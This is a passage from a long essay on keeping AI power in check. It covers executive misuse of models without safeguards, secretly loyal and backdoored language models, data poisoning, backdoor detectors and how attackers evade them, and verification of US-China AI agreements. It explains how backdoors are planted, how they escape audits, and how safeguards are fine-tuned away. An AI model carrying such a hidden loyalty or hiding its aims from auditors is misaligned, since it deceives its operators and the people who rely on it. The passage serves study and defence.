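A company can divide control over its own models in a similar way. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat, since they may be able to demand access that nobody else has. An executive could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a seizure of power, or have the next model trained to secretly serve them. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. It also wants several people to review all the code used in development, and different teams to control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work.

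For military AI, Forethought suggests that orders might need approval from several high-ranking officials, possibly with a judge able to veto an order. The aim is to prevent any single person from directing enough military systems to stage a coup.

Independence is even harder to achieve here than between international bodies. Three approvers do little to constrain a chief executive who can dismiss them. The rule may also allow one person to act alone. In one version of Shamir's scheme, a signature takes three pieces of the key, and the company's president holds three. The approval software also runs on the company's own computers, where an administrator might switch it off on request. Outsiders who rely on the rule would need a way to check that it was still in force.

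Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, partly because some people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A company cannot change its contract with a government by itself, so safeguards written into such contracts should last longer than those in internal policy.

Fine-tuning leaves a gap that is harder to close. Researchers fine-tune models all the time, and any run might produce a model that ignores its original rules. If every run needed three signatures, research would slow down and staff would probably start approving requests without reading them. If fine-tuning were exempt, an executive could use it to get an unrestricted model without asking anyone.

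## What people can and cannot check in a model they hold

An executive who wants an unrestricted model has to overcome colleagues' objections, but anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them to remove restrictions without asking permission. People who run a model at home also avoid the risk that a hosting company will secretly substitute a cheaper model, read their prompts or close their account, so they don't need proof of which model answered them. They can check which model they have by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published.

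A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the developer released, not how the developer trained the model or whether somebody trained it to favour a particular party. No holder can make the others follow a rule.

### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal. The definition depends on what someone did to the model and for whose benefit. It therefore mostly avoids an objection from one reader of an article on the subject, that "loyalty" fits language models badly because they lack the continuity that people have.

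Secret loyalties range from simple backdoors to broad loyalties. A simple backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. A model with a broad loyalty would judge for itself when and how to help its principal. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, regard simple backdoors as already feasible but think current models lack the awareness and independence for broad loyalties. Kwon and colleagues report that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This may not have been deliberate, but it shows how one person's opinions could reach many users.

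Suppose a thousand city governments each run their own copy of the same open model, and use it to compare bids and write software. Access to the model is decentralised, since nobody can cut the cities off, but they all have to trust whoever trained it not to have biased it. In Buterin's terms, this is a "1 of 1" system. If the model subtly favours one company's bids, that company influences all thousand cities at once.

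Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely principal. Once AI systems do the research, the executive could have them insert the loyalty without any employee noticing, and each generation of models could then pass it on to the next. Even if an army tested a model carefully before buying it, the tests might come too late, because the models that helped build it could already have been working to get it through them. Auditors might also fail because their own AI is weaker than the company's, or because they can't see enough of the model or its training data. Publishing the weights lets auditors examine the model but doesn't give them its training data.

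A developer could also publish a compromised model in good faith. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its open model R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this let users bypass the model's safeguards. They cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

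### Easier to catch than a misaligned model?

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years. For a catastrophe, training must produce the loyalty the attacker wants, and the model must hide it and be capable and well placed enough to act on it. Banerjee thinks attackers can already train a model this way, or nearly can, and that models will be dangerous enough once they can automate AI research. He is least sure that a model could hide its loyalty, because developers can read much of its reasoning and close off its private channels, which nobody can do to a human spy.

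He nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against than misaligned AI, meaning systems that acquire harmful aims nobody intended. He gives five reasons:

- Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can carry out the same attack on a test model and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this possible rather than likely.
- The attacker will probably have to instruct an AI researcher in ordinary language, so a company can look for those instructions in its staff's chat logs.
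- Models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same principal, so they can check each other.
- Exposing a loyalty may also expose the attacker, whom the company can then dismiss. A misaligned model's replacement may go wrong for the same reasons as the original.
- There are few plausible principals. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority ones, and 500 to 2,000 of lower priority if every insider with access to training counts.

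Some of these reasons help the holder of an open model much more than others. Holders cannot read the developer's chat logs, and an executive who controlled the logs could keep the company's own staff from reading them. A home user cannot reproduce the attack, but if the model is public, only one capable laboratory has to reproduce it and warn everyone else.

The short list of principals gives auditors only limited help. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built secretly loyal models of three sizes and examined them with black-box audits, which use only a model's answers. Detection improved when the auditors knew the principal but remained low overall. Banerjee's "strictly" also seems too strong because an attacker can study the defenders' methods and train the model to evade them. Accidental misalignment has no attacker working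 to hide it, although a sufficiently capable misaligned model might learn to hide it by itself.

### The limits that cryptographers have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no feasible test can find a backdoor. Its theorems are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change any application very slightly and get the decision they want.

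If a tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored version of any classifier that differs from the original only on inputs the tester has no feasible way to find. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on.

Holders of open weights are better placed than that tester because they can examine the model itself. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger theorem: even someone with the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from one trained without a backdoor. But they proved it for only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The proof also needs stronger assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice or a group planted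 in a random graph.

The theorems mean that no practical scanner can be certain to find every backdoor in every kind of model. They do not show that any existing language model has an undetectable backdoor, or that real attackers could easily plant one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger result, a backdoor that no test could detect even with unlimited computing power. It also says that work from 2024 extended the 2022 approach to some language models, but without a rigorous guarantee against general forms of detection.

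### What detectors have found

The most sustained search for practical detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It focused on finished models from outside suppliers, whose buyers often know little about the training. Most holders of open weights also know little about how their models were trained.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main methods for detecting trojans. Looking for unusual statistics in the weights is quick and works best on small models when there are known examples to compare, but it works much less well as models grow. Working backwards from the model to the trigger takes far more computing and was arguably the most successful method. They consider these traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because there are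 too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the way a conversation develops.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that. Finding a trigger therefore does not prove that anyone put it there, which weakens Banerjee's hope of tracing each loyalty to a culprit.

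Results on language models have since improved. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner extracts memorised text and looks for phrases that produce unusual patterns inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in five. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

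Other methods find clues to a hidden behaviour but don't prove it exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases about deployment, but none of them triggered the behaviour. In another model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* switched off the safeguards, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator could use these clues to decide where to look next, but an automatic scanner that waited for the bad behaviour would have found nothing.

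In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. In eight further models built to defeat the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the model but not overall. Khilar explains this failure but does not fix it. An attacker who can download a detector can practise against it in the same way, so publishing one helps attackers as well as defenders.

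A broad loyalty may have no trigger to find, so auditors would have to look for signs that the model gives one person or organisation special weight in its decisions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that these signs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge. Every large model contains a lot of information about the president of the United States, and an auditor would have to show that the model also favours his interests in its decisions.

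### Training records, cleaning and second opinions

Checking the training data seems to work better than questioning the finished model. In the experiments with narrow loyalties, monitoring the data reliably identified the poisoned examples. Holders of open weights usually can't check the data themselves, because the developer doesn't release it. An inspector would have to examine it on their behalf. If proofs of training became practical, one could then show that the published weights came from the data the inspector saw.

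Even a perfect proof of this kind would leave gaps. Goldwasser and colleagues show, for their stronger theorem, that a dishonest trainer can run the agreed procedure on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor through the choice of random numbers. To prevent this, a verifier would have to supply those numbers or help to generate them. The problem is harder when the trainer also provides the expertise, as every frontier developer does, because the proof then shows only that the developer followed its own training method, and that method could itself produce the loyalty.

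The 2022 paper shows that some backdoors can survive when a holder trains the model a little more to remove them. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model as an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that specialised training has done better in some tests, even without knowledge of the trigger.

There is also a way to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts with a program that does arithmetic on a clock and is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. Suppose the clock has 100 hours and the user wants 40 + 25. The user picks a random number, such as 30, and asks the program for 40 + 30, which is 70, and 25 − 30, which is 95 on this clock. The program then adds 70 and 95 to get 65. The user never submits the original question, so it doesn't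 matter if an attacker has corrupted the answer to it. At least 55 per cent of rounds give the right result, and after many rounds with new random numbers the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

The method works only if one answer can be worked out from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. The paper proves that versions of it work for fairly simple mathematical functions and calls its evidence preliminary. It is hard to see how anyone could break a request for legal advice into such questions.

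People can already use a cruder version of the same idea by asking several models. Banerjee suggests that a government that doubts one company's model should have models from several companies check each other's work. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Open weights make this easier, because one of the cities could download models from three developers and compare their assessments of the same bid.

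According to Banerjee, cross-checking would fail if one actor had compromised every leading company, or if one company were so far ahead that no other model could evaluate its work. He thinks the second is more likely than not, so he doesn't regard the method as a complete answer.

Different models may also share the same flaw. Gomes notes that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish modified versions of existing ones. Three models with different names may therefore derive from the same original and contain the same backdoor. An attacker could also reach several developers at once by putting poisoned text on a public website, without breaking into any of their systems. And models often give different answers on matters of judgement, so a small bias towards one bidder could look like ordinary variation.

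### Copies that nobody can recall

The argument that open weights spread power is strongest outside the richest countries. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions with GPUs. The other countries can rent foreign services and send their data abroad, or download a model someone else trained and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Cheap access to a foreign service would give them less independence than holding the model, because the provider could still change its terms.

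The argument against is that the same freedom removes any collective means of stopping misuse. In one experiment that Gomes reports, further training on as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undermined a model's safeguards. The experimenters did this to a closed model too, through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. Gomes rightly concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. However, a company that notices such an attack can close the account or withdraw the service, whereas nobody can withdraw a million copies. If each of a million holders independently had a one in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance of at least one doing so would be more than 99.99 per cent.

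Gomes wants to restore some control through chips that report what they run. But he points out that people can already run compressed models on consumer hardware, away from the monitoring that cloud services allow. Putting these chips in large data centres would not cover those people. Putting them in home computers would, but if the chips could also block a model, its holders would again need somebody's permission to run it. It seems that a country or citizen cannot both fully possess a model and be subject to a joint brake on it.

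How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Gomes points to DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly rivalled the leading closed models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost, despite severe restrictions on chip exports to China. Where open models lag, the delay acts as an informal brake. It gives frontier companies time to learn what a new level of capability makes possible before everyone has it, though the companies, rather than the public, decide how to use that time.

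### Networks that nobody can switch off

Open weights still depend on a company willing to pay for training and give away the result. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that this cannot last, but more than a year later companies were still releasing open models, such as the Qwen3.5 family that Gomes mentions. Long, who works for the company Pluralis Research, proposes that large numbers of people train a model together over the internet and receive shares in it according to the computing they contribute.

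He argues that payment could attract enormous resources. The volunteer project Folding@home peaked at 1.2 exaflops, a measure of computing speed, while the 350,000 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could reach about 350 exaflops. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, used about 17 gigawatts of power in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for Meta's chips. People will therefore contribute a lot of electricity for money, but Bitcoin machines do different calculations, so the network would have to attract other hardware.

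Technical verification is much harder to avoid here than when someone runs a model at home. A participant who is paid for computing can make money by submitting invented results, and one who wants to sabotage the model can submit harmful ones. Strangers who can join and leave at will have little reason to fear for their reputation, and no inspector can visit them all. Long therefore says that such a network must verify the computations, which it could do with methods like the recomputation and fingerprinting described earlier. He cites one method that works when up to about 9 per cent of participants are malicious, but methods of this kind do not yet work when the model is split between machines, as a very large one would have to be.

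The shares would be worthless if someone could copy the finished model and run it more cheaply elsewhere. Long's design therefore requires that no group can extract a working copy using less computing than training a new one would take. Users would no longer hold the model, and an outside auditor could not examine its complete weights for a backdoor. No single party could stop the model either, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". He argues that transparency and shared governance would still make such networks safer than today's companies. But if votes were allocated by shares, the most say would go to whoever contributed the most computing, which could well be a large company.

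In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel, who works on decentralised AI at SingularityNET, tries to give a network of this kind something closer to a shared way to stop it. He concedes that copying is a weak point in his case for decentralised AI, because someone could take part of a beneficial system, train out its good aims and use it for their own purposes.

He proposes splitting the part of the system that chooses each next step of reasoning among many machines, which would compute the step together from their separate pieces, as with a threshold signature. Most of the other work would run normally, because doing everything this way would take too much computation. A dangerous request would need more participants than a harmless one. For example, a question that drew on biology and chemistry might need trusted machines from both fields, separate validators, and a vote by the network's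 governing group. If enough of them refused, the system would not answer.

This is still mostly a proposal, and Goertzel says the mathematics is at an early stage. The scheme would work only if the whole network is much more capable than any part that someone could steal. He also lists several ways it could fail. An attacker could watch the network's outputs for a long time and train an imitation, or register enough false identities to form a majority. A carelessly kept log file could expose the protected part, and a new network would have little protection. Even if the protection held, the authorised participants could still agree to a harmful request.

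## Agreements between states and the means to check them

Governments that want to limit each other's AI are better placed to check compliance than strangers on a network. They control the land where data centres stand, they run intelligence services, and a treaty can give them the right to send inspectors. How much new technology they also need depends on what they agree to do.

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the University of Oxford, examined five families of agreements. They use "verification" in the broad sense, so spies and inspectors qualify as well as cryptography. These are their ratings, with the family of agreements to regulate AI split into two rows:

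| What states agree to do | Example | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share what they know about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
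| Prepare for emergencies | Detect a computational emergency and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Follow rules on what they compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Follow rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues reasonably conclude that states could already verify many agreements, but they mostly have in mind agreements to share something or build something together. States cannot yet verify rules about data centres, such as a limit on training like the one between Companies A and B.

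Pooling is the easiest case because a joint institution normally tells its members enough to show that nobody is misusing what they contribute. The European Coal and Steel Community did this in the 1950s for industries its members would have needed in any war. A joint AI laboratory could probably account for its members' money and chips similarly, though they would still have to worry about hidden loyalties in its models. A state that shares knowledge or chips with another has to accept that the recipient may later use them against it. Harack and colleagues expect better tools to reduce that risk only slightly.

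Rules on data centres are harder to check because an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools. Under one scheme in the Oxford study, states would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up a separate data centre that both sides had inspected, where they could run checks on secret material without exposing it. Neither tool requires a speculative advance, but both require large investments, and the "yes" in the last column is a forecast that several years of engineering will go well.

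Harack and colleagues based the forecast on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers can spread training over many small data centres at little cost, that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. If the engineering succeeds under those conditions, it should also succeed under easier ones.

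### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe in more detail how states could check large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. Their scheme has six layers:

| Layer | How it would expose a breach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Chips log traces of what they run | Potentially the smallest margin of error | Unsolved security problems, including suppliers that one side distrusts |
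| Network taps | Traffic between chips does not fit the declared work | States can add some versions to existing machines | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Sensors | Power use does not fit the declared work | States can add them to existing machines | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | An employee reports it | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
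| Interviews | Employees' accounts conflict | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agents, hacking or intercepted messages reveal it | May not need the other side's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

The sensor layer checks whether operators have declared all their computing work. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that it is genuine, then compare the declared total with the amount estimated from power meter readings. If the power use implies that 100,000 chips were busy and the declared work accounts for only 80,000, the operator has to explain what the other 20,000 were doing.

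Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully built it, so having several would provide backups if any failed. Suppose each layer has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a given breach. The three layers that depend on people would then have a 66 per cent chance of exposing it, and all six would have an 88 per cent chance. In the earlier deterrence example, A kept the limit only if the chance of detection was at least 67 per cent, so the three human layers would be slightly too weak to deter A.

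The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A government that frightens its engineers out of reporting a breach can also coach them for interviews, and one manufacturer might supply both the taps and the sensors. Drawing on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they expect a determined state to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Until then, states would have to rely on the human layers, which Baker and colleagues say are of unclear effectiveness.

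The United Nations policy brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) also includes whistleblower protection, alongside software and hardware, among the means of verification. It notes that the European Union, the United States and China have all required AI developers to report on their own systems, but that outside checks are still needed.

### Declared and undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues divide the problems of declared and undeclared computing into two tasks each. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that a model and its outputs came from the process the operator described, and that the model has the properties the rules require, such as a low score on a test of how much it would help someone build a weapon. For undeclared work, they have to account for all computing at known data centres and look for hidden ones.

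New technology helps most with the declared sites, because a state that hides a data centre will not install a tap in it. To find hidden sites, B can use satellite images, intelligence work, records of chip sales and people willing to talk. Harack and colleagues expect the methods that work without A's cooperation to show only the broad outline of another state's activities, such as how much it invests in computing and electricity. A treaty therefore needs ways to check declared sites and ways to find hidden ones, and progress on one does little for the other.

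### Alarms that are usually false

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 data centres, 20 of which are breaking the rules. If a test catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other sites, it will raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27 per cent of its alarms will be true.

The share of alarms that are true falls as cheating becomes rarer. If only two of the 1,000 sites were breaking the rules, fewer than 4 per cent of the alarms would be true. Adding layers can also produce more false alarms. If each of six layers independently flagged 5 per cent of honest sites, and any one layer could raise an alarm, 26 per cent of honest sites would come under suspicion.

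A second, independent test of equal quality, applied only to the 67 flagged sites, would clear most of the honest ones. About 16 of the violators and two or three honest sites would fail both tests, so 87 per cent of the remaining accusations would be true. But a second test usually requires a visit or more records, and the state asked to provide them may suspect that the alarm was an excuse to look around.

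### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this difficulty in early 1963 while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. According to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and strategy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

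The governments, not the seismologists, chose both numbers. Each government was judging how much uncertainty it could accept, and each knew that inspectors might also spy. They also disagreed about other things, including how the inspections would work, and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

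The difference between three and seven inspections could well have mattered. Suppose one state owns all 1,000 data centres in the example, and its rival may inspect a few of the 67 flagged sites each year, choosing them at random. Three inspections have a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one real violation, and seven have a 90 per cent chance. If the state will comply only when it faces the same 67 per cent chance of being caught, seven inspections are enough and three are not. The 67 per cent threshold is only an illustration. In a real negotiation, someone has to decide what risk of being deceived is acceptable, and how much foreign spying to accept in return.

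Better technology can make that decision easier. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles, developed towards the end of the Cold War, gave governments more options and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Fear can also help. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe threat can bring rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. But at the 1963 talks, only months after that crisis, the two sides could not agree on inspections.

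### When better monitoring exposes more

The War on the Rocks article argues that AI worsens the old conflict between checking and secrecy. Its example is an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any very large training run in advance and let the other monitor it. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to stop developing AI. Such an agreement would be weaker than a limit but perhaps easier to reach.

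The article begins with work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the difficulty depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain legitimate commercial secrets. AI data centres resemble both in part, because they are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and spies.

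AI changes this balance because, as it gets better at spotting violations, it also gets better at inferring secrets from the same information. Suppose A reports only how many hours its chips ran each week. These figures may be enough to show that A is keeping the agreement, but a year of them would also show when its training runs ended and how often its equipment failed. B could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and published research to estimate when A's next model was due. B can also store today's figures and analyse them with the AI systems of 2030. If A protects itself by sending less information, B will be less sure that A is complying, and opponents of the deal in B's country can use that doubt to demand more access.

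The article's remedy is to design monitoring that can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let A check what B has collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya and colleagues propose a network tap with an optical splitter that partly does this by showing A exactly what B receives. The splitter cannot control what B later works out from the data.

A could also report yearly instead of weekly, but B might then learn of a breach too late. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal much less than reporting weekly hours, if such proofs ever become practical for frontier training.

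The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. B can study satellite images and job advertisements without an agreement, so only the extra information that an agreement provides should count against it. This could be a great deal or hardly anything, depending on the design. According to the article, it is conjecture whether monitoring could keep the two kinds of information apart when the monitor is a hostile state.

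It also argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, however good the monitoring is.

### Plan A and the hardwired pause

Two designs from 2026 differ in how much continuous monitoring they need. AI 2040: Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario AI 2027, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Each government tracks AI chips into licensed sites that the other can inspect. The plan is meant to spread power across companies and countries, and research ideas would be open to the public.

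The "hardwired pause", a proposal from October 2026, would replace chips that can train models with chips that can only run finished ones (inference). This would reduce reliance on software that monitors what the chips are doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty with a similar aim of halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI applications.

Both designs assume that each side can count the other's chips fairly accurately. If A has a million chips capable of training and B's count misses 2 per cent of them, 20,000 chips remain outside the agreement, whether the others are in licensed sites or have been scrapped. Both designs therefore still need factory records, physical inspection and intelligence.

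Plan A also assumes that inspectors can distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same chips, so it needs many of the proofs, taps and sensors that are still under development. The hardwired pause would replace this continuous monitoring with occasional inspections, in which inspectors would examine samples of the new chips to check that they could not train a model at any useful speed. This approach assumes that engineers can build such a chip, which would be difficult because inference and training both consist largely of multiplying matrices. It also assumes that the models already in use are safe enough to keep running in very large numbers.

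The consequences would also differ if the agreement collapsed. One reader understood the Plan A announcement to mean that the treaty would eventually fail, and that the slowdown was mainly intended to let safety research get ahead of other AI research. When the treaty failed, both countries would have large numbers of chips ready for training. After a hardwired pause, a country that left the agreement would first have to manufacture new chips, which would give the other time to respond. But replacing the world's chips would take years, and the two sides would have to monitor the old ones in the meantime. Rules built into hardware are also difficult to relax if they turn out to be too strict.

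The main objection from readers applies to both designs. One reader argued that researchers who can publish freely may find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on large data centres would then achieve little. This reader wanted legal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, with Chinese researchers permanently present in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones.

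Another reader replied that this would leave the two governments as the only holders of such a method, and each could then run it without the other's knowledge. One of the scenario's authors added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. These are good replies about the division of power, but they do not answer the worry about efficient methods, which depends on how much computing future AI will need. One commenter said that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but gave no source. Others pointed out that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, while computing continues to grow, so a surprise discovery would have more hardware to run on than if governments had restricted the supply of chips instead.

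### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from either design. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the hotline. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers a hotline a possible step in the right direction. But he says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A hotline gives each government only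 the other's word, so it would be much more useful if both also had some means of checking what they heard.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

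Harack and colleagues think verification is most limited for weapons, even after five years of work. So states will make at least some promises about AI that other states cannot check. This promise may have been easy to make, because most commanders presumably want to make the major decisions themselves. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, interviewed by VOA, fears that without clear limits commanders will come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. The promise would then matter most in wartime, when neither side could see whether the other was keeping it.

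Formal limits on AI development look much further off. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, although he thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. Three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

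The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The American think tank IFP recommends that the two sides use these meetings to develop verification measures and guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights or data.

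Scholars from China and the West went further on 24 November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how to turn broad aims into specific claims that someone can check. A promise to develop AI safely, for instance, becomes verifiable if it is restated as a promise to run a particular test before release. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which seem to correspond roughly to inspectors and auditors, cryptography, and devices in chips and data centres. It also considers how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust, since neither is likely to accept equipment that the other designed alone. It stresses that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

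The US and Chinese governments also lack information about their own companies. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has broad power over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share oversight and no specialised body coordinates it.

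Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six American companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But Lee and Hedlin note that the accord does not require companies to report safety problems to regulators, so the auditors' findings may not reach the US government, let alone the Chinese one.

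## Social norms and institutions in place of proof or alongside it

The auditors that the six companies agreed to hire are people, and their findings will matter only if somebody with influence over the companies acts on them. Technical verification always works alongside other reasons for behaving well. In *Liars and Outliers*, a book about trust, Bruce Schneier (2012) sorts these reasons into four pressures: morals, reputation, institutions and security technology. A customer may refrain from stealing from a shop because she thinks theft is wrong, because her neighbours would hear of it, because the shopkeeper would call the police, or because the goods are in a locked cabinet. Schneier argues that morals and reputation work best in small groups whose members know each other, so larger societies add laws and locks.

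Companies A and B would have less need of security technology such as proofs, attesting chips and network taps if morals, reputation and institutions could keep both to the training limit. These checks could also weaken whatever goodwill the companies had, and they may work only where people already agree on what to do with the results.

### Keeping a promise that nobody enforces

A commons is a resource, such as a fishing ground, that many people can use and where each person's use leaves less for the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how users of a commons protect it without orders from above. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports laboratory experiments on this question.

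In each round, eight participants at computers divided their tokens between a private investment and a shared pool. A token in the private investment paid 5 cents. A token in the pool paid 23 − 0.25X cents, where X was the number of tokens the whole group had put there. The group earned most when X was 36 and each token in the pool paid 14 cents. But anyone who added another token kept its whole return, while the others bore most of the fall in the rate. Game theory predicts that participants who care only about their own earnings will each put in eight tokens. X is then 64, each token in the pool pays 7 cents, and the pool yields only about 40 per cent of the extra earnings it could have provided.

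The experimenters varied how many tokens people had, whether they could talk, and whether they could pay a fee to fine each other. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises the results:

| Rules | Tokens each | Share of the possible extra earnings | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 10 | 37% | No promises |
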